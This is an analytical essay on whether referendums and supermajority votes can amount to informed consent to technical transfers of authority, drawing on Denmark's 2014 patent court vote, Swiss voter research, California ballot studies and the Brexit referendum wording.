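# Can referendums and supermajorities meaningfully decide complex, technical transfers of authority?

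## What would it take for a vote to count as informed consent to a transfer of authority?

In May 2014 Danes voted on whether an international court should take over most disputes about European patents from Danish judges. A clear majority said yes, according to Danmarks Statistik's *Folkeafstemning 25. maj 2014* (2014).

A transfer of authority is a decision by a body that holds a public power to let another body exercise it with binding effect. Parliaments often make such transfers to regulators, central banks and courts, usually without seeking anyone else's approval. Some constitutions treat certain transfers as too serious for an ordinary majority of legislators. They require a referendum, an unusually large majority in parliament (a supermajority), or one of these if the other is missing. The usual justification is that people should consent before a new body gains power over them.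 It is much less clear that someone who votes "yes" on a patent treaty has given what a doctor would recognise as informed consent.

The same doubt now applies to artificial intelligence. AI developers train their systems on data about people they can't practically ask for consent one by one. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes that randomly selected assemblies give or refuse consent on everyone's behalf. Some people also want any delegation of authority to AI systems to require public approval.

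### Ways of approving a transfer

Popular votes differ in what triggers them. A mandatory referendum is one that the constitution requires before certain kinds of decisions take effect. An optional referendum takes place if enough citizens sign a demand for a vote on a law that parliament has already passed. In a popular initiative, citizens draft the proposal themselves and collect signatures to force a vote. A government or parliament may also call a referendum by choice.

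Government-called votes are the most common type at national level. Labud, Koelewijn and colleagues (2026), in *The World of Referendums*, counted 30 national votes in 2025: 14 government-called, ten optional, three initiatives and three mandatory. Voters approved nine of the 14 government-called proposals, a higher share than for any other type. But seven of the 14 were voted on in the Marshall Islands on a single day, so one year's figures are weak evidence. The pattern was different in the Swiss cantons, which held 97 votes that year. Voters there approved 28 of the 36 proposals put to mandatory votes and rejected 22 of the 28 popular initiatives.

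These labels record the legal trigger for a vote, which can hide who wanted it. Ecuador's four questions of November 2025 all came from the political leadership, yet Labud and colleagues leave them out of the government-called group. *The World of Referendums* (Brüggemann, Gut and colleagues, 2023), an earlier edition of the same survey, sorts votes by who starts them. It covers 3,072 national referendums since 1790, and those triggered by citizens occurred almost only in liberal democracies. Elsewhere, a referendum almost always happens because a standing rule requires it or somebody in power calls it.

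A vote may also be binding or advisory. Denmark had held only one advisory referendum by 2017, in 1986, according to its parliament, Folketinget (2017). In Swissinfo's *What it takes for a referendum to be fair*, the political scientist Robin Gut argues that politicians can ignore an advisory result they dislike and present one they like as backing for a plan they already had. Hungary's government did something close to the second in June 2025, when it consulted the public about Ukraine's entry into the European Union. The consultation had no legal basis and nobody could verify the government's announced 95% "no", but Viktor Orbán, then prime minister, repeatedly cited it in his dealings with the EU.

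Supermajority rules increase the support a proposal needs without changing who puts it to a vote. Denmark's constitution requires five sixths of parliament to approve a bill that hands over sovereignty. If the bill gets only an ordinary majority, it goes to the voters. Supermajority rules can also apply to voters, as in Nauru, where a constitutional amendment needs the support of two thirds of them. Switzerland requires a double majority for constitutional changes, one of voters and one of cantons. In February 2025, an initiative to keep the Swiss economy within ecological limits failed on both counts, with the support of 30% of voters and no cantons.

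### What informed consent means in medicine

Medical ethics has the most developed account of what agreement requires. Beauchamp and Faden (1995), in *Informed Consent*, start from the five elements bioethicists usually list: disclosure of the relevant facts, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and consent. They think the word "consent" obscures the important part, authorisation. A patient can yield to or comply with a doctor's plan without authorising anything. Authorising means intentionally giving permission, knowing that it is permission, with substantial understanding and without someone else controlling the outcome.

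The word "substantial" matters because nobody could give consent if it required full disclosure and complete understanding, yet a signature alone would make it meaningless. Beauchamp and Faden require material information, roughly what a reasonable patient needs to choose among the alternatives. They also report a 1982 survey that asked American physicians what informed consent meant to them. Only 26% mentioned the patient giving permission or agreeing, and 9% mentioned the patient making a choice. Most seem to have thought of it as explaining things. A government could easily make the same mistake by treating a leaflet posted to every household as enough to secure consent.

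Hospitals and regulators use "informed consent" in a second, thinner sense, to mean approval that satisfies their rules, whatever those rules are. A person can give one kind of consent without the other. A thoughtful teenager may truly authorise a treatment but be too young for the signature to count, and an adult may validly sign a form without understanding it. A properly run referendum always yields consent in the thinner sense. The dispute is over whether, and when, it also yields real authorisation.

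### From one patient to an electorate

A patient can refuse surgery, but a voter on the losing side of a referendum is still bound by the result. When Denmark voted in 2014 to join the patent court, the decision applied equally to the 833,023 people who voted no and to everyone who stayed at home. Research participants may withdraw from a study at any point, whereas a citizen who changes her mind about a court can't leave its jurisdiction on her own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* likewise contrasts medical consent, which a patient can take back, with a cast vote, which a voter cannot. A treaty may also go on binding people long after the voters who approved it have died, including people who were too young to vote on it or not yet born.

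Taken strictly, then, a majority can't consent for a minority. But requiring everyone's agreement to a shared rule would be worse, because any one person could veto it, and hardly anyone thinks a change in traffic regulations needs unanimous agreement. Kyi and colleagues make a related point about personal data. The harms fall on groups, one person's data reveal things about others, and one person's refusal changes very little. For decisions like these, the realistic choice is between collective agreement and no agreement. Collective agreement is a loose substitute for consent, but the comparison with medicine is still useful because we can ask how well placed the people who said yes were to agree.

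### Five tests

Competence, one of the elements of informed consent in medicine, can be left out here because election law settles in advance who may vote. The rules differ from place to place. On the same day in November 2025, voters in the canton of Vaud refused voting rights to people under general guardianship, while voters in Zug narrowly granted them. The remaining elements, adjusted for a decision that people make together, give five questions to ask of any vote on a transfer of authority.

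1. Was the relevant information available? Voters need at least to know who gains which power, who loses it and what follows from a no, and they need to hear it from both sides and in time. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, regards one month between announcement and vote as the "absolute minimum", Swissinfo reports.

2. Did voters understand enough to choose by their own aims? More disclosure can mean less comprehension, since a consent form that lists every serious risk may grow too long to follow. Philosophers disagree about how much understanding valid consent needs. Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that consent can be valid even when the person has not understood everything that the asker ought to disclose. The test here asks for enough understanding to connect the proposal with what the voter wants. A voter who knows that the detail is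 beyond her, and follows a party she has good reason to trust, might pass it.

3. Was refusal a real option? Unattractive alternatives don't spoil consent by themselves: someone whose only choices are an unpleasant drug and death can still agree to the drug. On one account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, what spoils it is an asker who unfairly cuts down the options, as a robber does. So a country that would lose trade by staying outside a treaty can still consent to the treaty. If its government intends to go ahead whatever the result, it has offered voters no choice at all.

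4. Was the thing approved specific? Bioethicists usually frown on blanket consent to whatever the doctor thinks best, and a transfer of authority always has some of that in it, because voters approve a decision-maker without seeing its decisions. No Dane could know in 2014 how the patent court would rule. But a leaflet from the Danish business ministry, Erhvervsministeriet, did tell them which cases would move there and that the rulings would take direct effect in Denmark. What has to be specific is the power and its limits. Agreement in principle is not enough, as Slovenia found: an advisory vote in 2024 favoured assisted dying, and about 53% of voters then rejected the actual law in 2025.

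5. Can the approval be withdrawn? No voter can do this alone, but an electorate or its parliament sometimes can. Where the body that gave the power can still supervise it and take it back, the transfer is a delegation. The political scientist Alice el-Wakil told Swissinfo that in a democracy "no institutional actor ever has the final word". That seems truer of a national law than of a treaty with twenty other signatories.

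How strictly to apply these tests depends on the stakes. In medicine, the standard for consent is higher when an intervention is riskier, more consequential or more controversial, so creating a patent court presumably requires less than creating a shared army. The tests also conflict with one another, because a treaty that specifies every limit is nearly unreadable, but a one-line question that voters can easily understand leaves someone else to fill in the limits.

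### Consent, veto and legitimacy

A vote can fail most of these tests and still be worth holding, because it can supply things that are weaker than consent.

A vote to approve a transfer of authority has to meet a higher standard than a vote to veto one, because approval moves power and a veto leaves it where it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a patient's refusal of an operation often stands even if the patient lacks the information or capacity to consent autonomously. Something similar holds for electorates. In November 2025, Ecuador's voters rejected all four questions put to them, with 60% against lifting the ban on foreign military bases. Whether those voters had studied the security case hardly matters to the veto. The decision may still have been a mistake, since a veto protects people from any transfer they haven't agreed to, including good ones.

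The other is legitimacy, which gives people, including those on the losing side, a reason to accept a decision as binding. A vote under fair and settled rules can confer it even if few voters followed the detail, much as elections confer it on governments whose manifestos most people never read. But the appearance of legitimacy is easy to create. Guinea's ruling junta put a new constitution to the vote in September 2025 and announced 89% in favour on a turnout of 88%; Labud and colleagues describe severe restrictions on the media and an opposition boycott. Gut explains that referendums attract such rulers because they need no rival candidates and let the ruler pick the subject, the wording and the date. Research by Sergio Velasco and Alberto Penadés suggests that the tactic works, in that dictators often last longer after such votes. A vote can apparently strengthen a government's hold on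 power even when voters have consented to very little.

### Two answers

People who think a vote on a technical transfer can give something like consent, beyond a veto or legitimacy, can compare the voter to a patient. A patient doesn't need to understand pharmacology to consent to treatment. She knows how much risk she will accept and what she wants her life to be like, and the doctor has no special expertise in either. Likewise, a voter may know nothing about patent law and still have a considered view on whether foreign judges should bind Danish firms. Mara Labud, in Swissinfo's *Swiss report sheds light on state of direct democracy worldwide*, calls direct democracy the "most direct way" for people to choose the rules they live by.

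Plato compared ruling to medicine and concluded that both belong to experts. A standard reply uses the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician. Suppose a question has a right answer and each voter, judging independently, has a 55% chance of finding it. A majority of 1,001 such voters will be right more than 99.9% of the time. But if each voter's chance is only 45%, the majority will almost certainly be wrong. The result also depends heavily on independence, because if a thousand voters all follow one party's advice, their votes are much closer to one judgment than to a thousand.

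Sceptics build on that last point, arguing that by the time a technical transfer reaches the ballot, its negotiators have made all the choices that matter. More than twenty European countries had agreed on the patent reform before any Dane voted on it, and the ballot paper had two boxes, "Ja" and "Nej", as Denmark's interior ministry explained in *Folkeafstemning om den fælles patentdomstol*. Voters could not ask for a different court, or for the same court with narrower powers. Many would have learned what the bill meant from the parties that had just voted on it. On this view, people who vote yes are accepting a text that others wrote, like the patient who goes along with the plan.

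Governments win most of the referendums they call. They may be manipulating voters, or they may have learned to ask only for what voters will accept, and approval rates can't distinguish between the two. Better evidence would be what voters knew when they chose, whether their answers changed with the wording of the question, and what governments did after voters said no.

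## How much do voters understand, and what do they do when a proposal is too complex?

A Dane who spent a weekend reading the patent court agreement before the 2014 referendum would have understood the question better, but would almost certainly not have changed the result. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that because one vote hardly ever decides anything, people gain little from studying what they vote on, and many sensibly don't bother. This is known as rational ignorance. Benz and Stutzer (2002), in *Are Voters Better Informed When They Have a Larger Say in Politics?*, see a dilemma here because most people also believe that a democracy needs informed voters.

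A voter has little to gain personally from studying a complex proposal. Suppose two million other people vote, about the average for the Swiss federal votes studied in *Complex Ballot Propositions, Individual Voting Behavior, and Status quo Bias* (Hessami and Resnjanskij 2018), and she thinks the yes share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 40% and 60%. The chance that the others tie and her vote decides the result is about one in 400,000. If the right outcome is worth 1,000 francs to her, studying enough to turn a wrong vote into a right one has an expected value of a quarter of a centime. The value is higher if she cares about everyone the decision affects, because the stakes then grow with the population, and some people enjoy reading about politics. Even so, we should not expect most voters to have read a treaty.

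Many voters would struggle to understand a complex proposal. Hessami and Resnjanskij cite an estimate by the political scientist David Magleby that a reader needed more than 17 years of formal education to understand the average proposition on California's ballots in the 1970s. The legal scholar Ilya Somin argues in *When Ignorance Isn't Bliss* that a voter must at least know that an issue exists and have a position on it. Most people probably don't meet even that standard on patent litigation until a campaign begins. Somin doubts that teaching voters more would help much, and would rather reduce what they need to know.

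### Cues in place of study

The usual reply to Downs is that voters already reduce the effort of becoming informed by relying on cues. These are signals, such as a party's recommendation, that voters use instead of studying the proposal.

The best-known evidence comes from California, where voters faced five competing insurance initiatives in 1988. Premiums were high and rising fast, the legislature was deadlocked, and the campaigns spent over $80 million (Lupia, 2004, *Models from The Democratic Dilemma*). In a poll reported in the Los Angeles Times (*The State*, 1988), 81% of respondents said the television commercials had made the issues more confusing.

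For *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994), Arthur Lupia asked voters leaving the polls what the insurance initiatives would do and whether they knew the insurance industry's position on each. Badly informed voters who knew that position voted much like well-informed ones, with a gap of less than 2.5 percentage points on every initiative. For badly informed voters who didn't know it, the gap was between 8 and 49 points. It was largest on Proposition 103, which the consumer advocate Ralph Nader supported. The proposition passed despite more than $60 million of opposing spending, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Head-On Voter Collision Totals Special Interests*. Voters disliked the insurers, so they could use the industry's position as a guide to what to reject.

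Lupia's knowledge score gave credit for leaving a wrong answer blank, so someone guessing at random could easily be counted as well informed. A stricter score counts only the answers given and subtracts one for each wrong answer. On that score, badly informed voters with the cue were three to eight points from the well-informed group, while those without it were 11 to 36 points away. The pattern still holds, but less clearly. Even the stricter score can't rule out that people who know where the insurers stand also follow politics more closely in other ways, which may explain some of the cue's apparent effect.

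Lupia calls a voter competent if she makes the same choice she would have made with more information. Informed consent requires more than this, because a voter can make that choice without really authorising anything.

In a simple model by Lupia and Mathew McCubbins, an endorser who shares the voter's interests tells the truth, and one with opposed interests lies. Advice is therefore worth following only if the voter thinks the endorser probably shares her interests and may know something she doesn't. For example, a voter might give a proposal a 40% chance of being good for her and then hear an expert endorse it. If she is 80% sure that the expert shares her interests, Bayes' rule raises her estimate to 73% [0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2)]. If she is only 50% sure, her estimate stays at 40%. Penalties for lying, or a good chance that someone will check the claim, can partly replace trust.

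A telephone survey of 1,464 Americans fits the model. Interviewers told some respondents that a talk-show host, either Rush Limbaugh or Phil Donahue, supported or opposed spending on new prisons, and then asked for their own opinion. Lupia reports that the host's influence depended on whether respondents thought he knew the subject and usually agreed with them. Sharing the host's ideology mattered only insofar as it affected those two beliefs.

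The voter's beliefs about the endorser also have to be correct. Lupia had already shown in his dissertation, *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes* (1991), that without reliable signals, perfectly rational voters can vote for the outcome they like least, which gives well-funded interests a way to manipulate the result.

Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue in *Democracy for Realists* (2016) that most people choose a party out of group loyalty and then adopt its positions. If so, voters who follow a party's recommendation leave the decision to its leaders without checking whether it serves their own interests. Jason Brennan goes further in *Against Democracy* (2016), arguing that people have a right not to live under decisions made incompetently. He is willing to consider giving better-informed citizens more political power.

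Legislators also rely on cues for most bills, as Lupia points out, which makes it harder to argue that they would decide better than voters. But in *Are the State's Voters Up to the Task?*, a piece for the Los Angeles Times, he writes that legislators need detailed knowledge that ordinary voters can do without, and that voters who know little need several competing endorsers to compare. His dispute with the critics is therefore partly a factual one about whether voters choose endorsers who want what they want, and whether they find out what those endorsers recommend.

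### What Swiss voters know and can explain

Survey teams in Switzerland have interviewed a sample of eligible voters after every federal ballot since 1981, so researchers can study these questions vote by vote. In her thesis, *Partisan, not ignorant* (2016), Céline Colombo defines a competent citizen as one who can give reasons for a decision. For *Justifications and Citizen Competence in Direct Democracy* (2016), she used such interviews to grade the reasons voters gave for their choices in 34 ballot decisions. Most voters understood arguments about the policies. Motivation was strongly linked to the quality of their reasons, while ability mattered less than she had expected.

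That is encouraging because it suggests that ordinary people can follow a policy argument when they care about it, but less so for patent courts, which few people care about. The measure is also imperfect because someone can give a clear reason that is false, or one picked up from a leaflet after deciding, while a voter who chose carefully may explain herself badly to an interviewer.

Colombo and Kriesi tried to separate the effect of arguments from that of party loyalty by comparing two Swiss votes, one on a fairly familiar asylum reform and one on a highly technical corporate tax reform. They interviewed a representative panel of 1,000 citizens at the start of the campaign and again just after the vote. People's views on the arguments and their party preference independently affected how they intended to vote. So voters weren't simply obeying their parties, but over the campaign they increasingly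 came to agree with their own party's arguments.

This weakens the hope that more information will produce better judgement, since people sort new information by party. But it doesn't quite prove the critics right. A voter may move towards her party's arguments because she trusts its judgement and has now heard its case, or because she is looking for reasons to agree with it. A panel survey of opinions can't easily separate the two.

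Other researchers look at whether votes match opinions. Richard Lau and David Redlawsk call a vote in an election "correct" if it is the one the person would have cast with full information. This standard is hard to apply to a referendum, which has no candidates to compare with the voter's preferences. Swiss studies therefore measure consistent voting, which means that a voter's choice fits her own views on the main arguments.

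Barbieri (2025), in *How People Make Up their Minds*, surveyed 1,823 people in Switzerland after the June 2023 votes on a minimum tax for multinationals and a climate law, and 1,157 people in California after two 2022 votes on sports betting. Respondents rated three arguments for each proposal and three against, which gave a score from −12 to +12. He asked about the arguments before asking how people had voted, so that they would be less likely to adjust their opinions to fit a vote they had just reported. In all four cases, people with higher scores were more likely to have voted yes.

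However, consistency is weak evidence of understanding. Someone can hold six false beliefs about a tax and vote consistently with all of them. And if people absorb arguments from their party during the campaign, as Colombo and Kriesi found, the party may have supplied both their opinions and their vote. A voter could then count as consistent on this measure without ever having thought about the question for herself.

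Barbieri found that 61% of Swiss voters knew what their preferred party recommended on the climate law, but only 43% did on the tax. Some of the difference may be the parties' fault, because their national and cantonal branches sometimes disagreed. Barbieri excluded 113 respondents on the tax vote because their party had given them conflicting advice, compared with two on the climate law. In California, fewer than a third of voters knew their party's position on either measure.

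Voters can rely on party cues instead of studying a proposal only if they know what the parties recommend. Fewer than half did on the more technical of the two Swiss questions, which weakens the reply to Downs on the kind of proposal where it matters most. More than 85% knew what the Swiss government recommended, so the most widely known cue came from a body that wanted the proposal to pass.

Knowing a party's recommendation helped people vote in line with their own views when the recommendation matched those views. In an experiment where the party's advice conflicted with information about the policy, voters tended to follow the party, although those with strong opinions on an issue relied more on the policy information. Most people probably start without strong opinions on a technical transfer of authority.

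### What complexity does to the vote

Voters who find a proposal too complex can stay at home, vote no or follow somebody they trust. Researchers have found signs of all three responses. Their findings disagree partly because they measure complexity in different ways.

Hessami (2016), in *How Do Voters React to Complex Choices in a Direct Democracy?*, counted the separate subjects covered by each of 153 Swiss federal proposals between 1978 and 2010. The share of yes votes rose with the number of subjects up to a point, then fell. Her explanation is that a proposal with more parts attracts a wider mix of supporters, but also makes it harder for voters to work out what it would mean for them, so they are more likely to reject it.

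She and Sven Resnjanskij then measured complexity differently, by counting the words the official booklet uses to explain and debate a proposal. The law requires these booklets to be short and neutral, so a longer entry should mean there was more to explain. The median was about 1,500 words, and four fifths of the proposals took between 900 and 2,300. They matched the counts to survey answers on 223 federal votes from 1981 to 2010. People who hadn't used the booklet reacted to complexity the same way as those who had, which suggests that the count reflects something about the proposals themselves and that voters weren't just tired of reading.

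More complex proposals got fewer yes votes. In an earlier version of *Complex ballot propositions, individual voting behavior, and status quo bias*, rejection rose by 5.3 percentage points for each standard deviation of complexity. Correcting for who didn't vote reduced this effect by 2.3 points. The figures in the 2018 version are almost the same, at 5.4 and 2.3.

The correction is needed because complexity also changes who votes. Hessami and Resnjanskij jointly estimated whether people vote and how they vote, allowing unmeasured traits to influence both. To separate the two decisions, they used the closeness of the result, which tends to raise turnout but gives people no obvious reason to prefer yes or no. Complexity turns some people against a proposal, but they found that it also discourages likely no-voters from taking part more than it discourages likely yes-voters. According to the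 model, only 47% of people who opposed the average proposal voted, compared with 68% of those who favoured it.

If two million people vote on a proposal with 53% support, it gets 1,060,000 yes votes and 940,000 no votes. Making the proposal one standard deviation more complex could affect those totals.

- With a drop of 5.3 points and no correction, support falls to 47.7%, and the proposal loses by 92,000 votes.
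- With the 2.3-point correction, support is exactly 50.0%, a tie.
- With the 2018 figures, support is 49.9%, and the proposal loses by about 4,000 votes.

The estimates are much too rough to settle a race that close, with standard errors of 1.3 points for the direct effect and 0.7 for the correction. The correction depends on the length of the whole ballot, so it should be smaller if only one of several proposals gets longer, because the ballot then grows by a smaller proportion. Across the full sample, moving every proposal and ballot from the 10th percentile of complexity to the 90th cuts average support by 5.6 points. Another 12% of the proposals, about 27 of the 223, would then fail.

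It is unclear how much of this is caused by complexity. Hessami and Resnjanskij control for the policy area, the type of vote and the year, and they find no sign that the government makes entries longer or shorter to help its own side. But complexity was not assigned at random. Proposals that take longer to explain may also change more, and some people will reject them for their content. Voters' own reports show a similar pattern. Those who said it was hard to form an opinion were 11.5 points less likely to vote and 4.7 points more likely to vote no, although people who already dislike a proposal may be readier to call it confusing.

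Researchers call this tendency to vote no "status quo bias", which means rejecting a change simply because it is new or because it is not understood. The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser showed in 1988 experiments that people stick with an existing arrangement more often than its merits explain. Working out whether to change also takes effort, which voters may decide not to make if they find the present arrangement tolerable. Education makes some difference, and the gap between less and more educated voters is about twice as large for very complex proposals as for simple ones.

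Another explanation is that voters simply make mistakes. Reiner Eichenberger and Angel Serna argued in 1996 that even random errors can hurt a good proposal. Suppose a proposal would benefit every voter by one unit, but each voter misjudges her own benefit by a random amount with a standard deviation of two. About 31% will wrongly think it harms them and vote no. If the errors were twice as large, 40% would vote no, and the proposal would still win a simple majority but fall short of two thirds. The same errors would also lead some voters to support a proposal that harmed everyone. Random mistakes pull results towards an even split, so they can't by themselves explain a general lean towards no.

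*All or Nothing*, a survey experiment on American ballot measures from 2022, suggests that voters lean towards "no" partly because of how they weigh a measure's provisions. The provisions respondents disliked counted for more than the ones they liked, and this effect was strongest on the most complex and least polarised issue tested. Technical transfers of authority are often both complex and relatively unpolarised.

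### When many questions arrive at once

A ballot can also be demanding because it carries several proposals. *Bounded Rationality and Voting Decisions over 160 Years* (Stadelmann and Torgler, 2013) analyzes 555 Swiss federal votes from 1848 to 2009. When a proposal was alone on the ballot, a canton was about 46 percentage points more likely to accept it if parliament recommended a yes. With three proposals on the same day, that difference grew by about nine points. On days with several proposals, the difference was also larger for those on which fewer people voted.

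Parliament may often recommend what people already want, so the 46 points shouldn't be read as its power over voters. The extra nine points are better evidence that busy voters rely on a trusted body. But the data are for whole cantons, so they can't show whether individual voters changed their minds. The Swiss government also chooses which federal proposals to put on the same ballot, and those it groups together may differ from those it presents alone.

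Stutzer, Baltensperger and Meier (2019), in *Overstrained Citizens?*, found much less to worry about. They combined official results, post-vote surveys and a long-running household panel, covering more than 3,500 federal and cantonal proposals. Because the government chooses the voting dates, they looked at how many cantonal votes happened to fall on the same day as a federal one. Voters knew most about a federal proposal when it was the only one on the ballot, and less when there were many cantonal votes alongside it. But they didn't vote for the status quo more often or move towards the parties at either end of the political spectrum. Having many votes in the preceding year also made little difference.

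Their knowledge measure was basic. Someone who could recall both the title and the content of a proposal counted as very informed, and about 70% of such people voted, compared with 30% of those who could recall neither. But a voter could remember that a proposal was about a minimum corporate tax without understanding how the tax works. The Swiss results also may not apply elsewhere. Stutzer and colleagues contrast their results with work by Ned Augenblick and Scott Nicholson, who found that Californians were more likely to choose the status quo on measures further down a long ballot.

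A crowded ballot and a difficult proposal affect voters differently. If parliament asks the public to approve a transfer of authority, confused voters who default to the status quo will vote no, while those who trust parliament will vote yes. The result may depend on which response is more common. In Barbieri's survey, people with no clear view on the minimum tax were more likely to have voted yes than no. The government's recommendation was very widely known and may have outweighed voters' preference for the status quo, though a single vote is weak evidence.

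### When is an uninformed no a mistake?

Campaigners sometimes tell people who are unsure to vote no. Whether this is good advice depends on what a no vote would preserve and how easily a yes vote could be undone.

Suppose a voter thinks a proposal has a 60% chance of bringing a gain of 100 and a 40% chance of bringing a loss of 200. The expected result is a loss of 20, so she should vote no even though she thinks the proposal will probably turn out well. If the country could withdraw early and limit the loss to 20, the expected result would be a gain of 52, and she should vote yes. Her vote changes because the transfer can be reversed, even though she understands the proposal itself no better than before. A vague or needlessly complicated text can be another good reason to vote no, because the people who drafted it may have something to hide.

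The same caution becomes a mistake when a no vote doesn't keep things as they are. If the other countries go ahead with a treaty, staying outside may have drawbacks the voter never considered. Ignoring good evidence just because it is secondhand is also a mistake. A voter whose trusted adviser has moved her estimate from 40% to 73% can't reasonably vote as if it were still 40%.

In 2006 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a useful check called the reversal test. If an international court already handled Danish patent disputes, would a voter who opposed creating the court want to return those cases to Danish courts? If she would oppose that change too, she needs a reason to think the present arrangement happens to be best, such as the cost of switching. Without one, she is probably just attached to what already exists.

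Voters who don't understand a proposal can abstain as a cautious alternative to voting no. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 1996 that if voters want the same things but some know more than others, the uninformed may do better to abstain and let the informed decide, even when voting takes no effort. Hessami and Resnjanskij think something like this happens in Switzerland, with some confused voters abstaining instead of voting no. The case for abstaining is much weaker when voters want different things, because the informed may then decide in their own favour.

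These arguments assess the decision by what the voter knew when she made it. By Lupia's standard of competence, however, a careful no vote still counts as a failure if the voter would have voted yes with more information. Such a vote may be a reasonable veto, but it is very weak evidence that people considered the transfer and rejected it on its merits.

### Does the right to vote make people learn?

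According to the theory of rational ignorance, voters learn only as much as their incentives justify, and a referendum can change those incentives. Benz and Stutzer argue that governments and interest groups have to explain a specific proposal if they want to win, and that people then start discussing it. It is embarrassing to have no opinion in those discussions, so voters benefit socially from learning about the proposal even though a single vote almost never decides the result.

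A 1996 survey asked about 65,000 people in 15 EU countries ten factual questions, such as how many states the union had and what its new currency would be called. The average score was 3.4 out of ten, and people in countries that had held a referendum on the EU did better. Surveys of more than 120,000 people between 1992 and 1997 also found that people felt better informed after a referendum. In Switzerland, about 7,500 people answered three questions on the political system, and residents of cantons with stronger rights to vote on issues knew more. Even so, only about 18% got all three right, and 24% got none.

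It's hard to say how much of this the voting rights caused. Only six of the countries in the 1996 comparison had held a referendum. Three of them, Austria, Finland and Sweden, had only just joined the EU, and people there could have learned a good deal from the news coverage of joining alone. Cantons may have strong voting rights because their residents were already interested in politics. The surveys before and after a referendum avoid some of these problems because they follow the same country over time, but they record how informed people felt, which may not match what they knew. Another of the ten questions was about the colours of the European flag, which someone could know without understanding a treaty.

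American evidence is less favourable. Seabrook, Dyck and Lascher (2015), cited by Stutzer and colleagues, found no link between direct democracy in US states and residents' general political knowledge. This casts doubt on the larger hope that the right to vote on issues makes citizens better informed in general, but it is compatible with the idea that a campaign teaches people about the proposal in front of them, which is the learning that consent needs. A country that rarely holds referendums can't count on the habits that Swiss voters have built up over decades, and its voters will have to learn most of what they know about a technical transfer from a single campaign.

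## How far can wording, bundling and campaigns change the answer?

People who care about the result of a referendum usually influence both the campaign and the ballot paper. The words on the ballot can affect the answer, as can bundling (putting several separable decisions into one yes-or-no question) and including an option that nobody has spelled out. Campaigners can also change people's minds. Only some of these influences make a result hard to trust, though losing sides tend to call them all manipulation.

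### The words on the ballot

A framing effect occurs when rewording a question changes people's answers, even though its substance stays the same. The pollster Donald Rugg published a famous example in 1941. When interviewers asked Americans whether their country should allow public speeches against democracy, 62% said no. When they asked a similar group whether it should forbid such speeches, only 46% said yes. Not allowing a speech means the same thing as forbidding it, so the choice of verb changed the result by 16 percentage points.

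Rugg's respondents had heard no campaign, so their answers are a poor guide to how people vote. The political scientists Craig Burnett and Vladimir Kogan found in a survey experiment that ballot language could change support for a measure, even on contentious questions of individual rights. But the effect shrank greatly when they told people which prominent interest groups had endorsed each side. This fits what Lupia found about the Californian insurance initiatives. Wording should therefore matter most when voters have heard little else, as may well happen with a patent court.

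UK law requires the Electoral Commission to publish its view on whether voters will understand a proposed referendum question. Its guidelines call for a question that is clear, simple, to the point and unambiguous, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 29th October 2013* (2013). The Commission revised the question on European Union membership twice. A 2013 bill asked whether the country "should be" a member. The Commission found that some people didn't know the UK was already a member, and recommended "remain" instead, according to The Irish Times' *Some British voters do not know they are in EU*.

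The question in the government's 2015 bill used "remain", with yes and no as the answers. This fixed the misunderstanding but named only one of the two outcomes. After testing the question, the Electoral Commission advised adding "or leave the European Union" and replacing yes and no with the two outcomes written out, according to Wired-Gov's *Electoral Commission recommends change to EU Referendum question* (2015). City A.M.'s *EU referendum* says the aim was to avoid bias. Parliament accepted the change.

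The Commission tests questions mainly through interviews and small group discussions. These reveal misunderstandings well but can't measure how many votes a wording would shift, so nobody knows whether the yes-or-no version would have changed the 2016 result. The result was close enough to make the question reasonable, but by polling day most voters had been through months of campaigning, after which ballot language should matter least.

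Leaving out a fact can do more harm than using slanted wording. In spring 2016, a Pennsylvania ballot question stated that judges had to retire at 70 and asked whether to raise the age to 75. The November version asked only whether judges should retire at 75, which voters could easily have mistaken for a new limit. Voters narrowly rejected the first version, in a vote that officials had already decided not to count, and narrowly approved the second. The spring vote coincided with party primaries and drew different people, so the wording may not explain the reversal. But under the November wording, someone who wanted judges to retire earlier could have mistakenly voted to let them stay longer, and that is a failure of consent whichever side won.

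### Several decisions in one answer

Bundling can defeat a proposal whose parts are all popular. Suppose a treaty has three provisions, each with 70% support, and people's views on them are unrelated. If voters say yes only when they like all three, the treaty gets about 34% of the vote.

Bundling can also pass a proposal whose parts are all unpopular. Suppose three equal groups of voters each gain five units from one provision and lose one unit from each of the other two. On separate votes, every provision loses by two to one. As a bundle, they leave every voter three units better off and pass unanimously. This looks more like a compromise than a trick, and most treaties are compromises. If a country voted on each part of a treaty separately, it could accept the benefits and refuse the obligations, and no other country would sign a treaty on those terms.

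In real referendums, the effect of bundling on support is hard to predict. In Hessami's Swiss data, support rose with the number of subjects in a proposal and then fell. Bundling can also make a result hard to interpret. In Australia's 1999 referendum, voters could approve a republic only together with a president chosen by parliament, and about 55% said no. Some of them were monarchists, while others wanted a republic with a directly elected president. The vote defeated that proposal but couldn't establish whether Australians wanted a republic.

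Under the Venice Commission's guidelines, the parts of a question should have an intrinsic connection. This test is sensible but open to dispute. For example, a court's powers and the way its judges are appointed are connected, but a voter may accept one and not the other.

### What did "Leave" mean?

On 23 June 2016, 51.9% of British voters chose to leave the European Union, on a turnout of 72%. "Remain" described an arrangement that people could look up, while "Leave" covered everything from staying in the single market, as Norway does, to trading with no special agreement.

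Leave won by about 1.27 million votes. If 635,000 of its 17.4 million supporters, roughly one in 27, preferred membership to a particular form of leaving, Remain would have beaten that form in a straight vote. A different group of that size could have opposed each form, so a majority for leaving is compatible with a majority against every available way of leaving. Those votes were never held, so it is impossible to say whether this was the case.

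In January 2019, British MPs rejected the government's Brexit withdrawal agreement by 432 votes to 202. In March they rejected all eight alternatives put to them, including a customs union, leaving with no deal and another referendum. Party tactics explain some of these votes, so they are weak evidence of what Leave voters wanted. But the referendum result didn't help MPs choose among the options.

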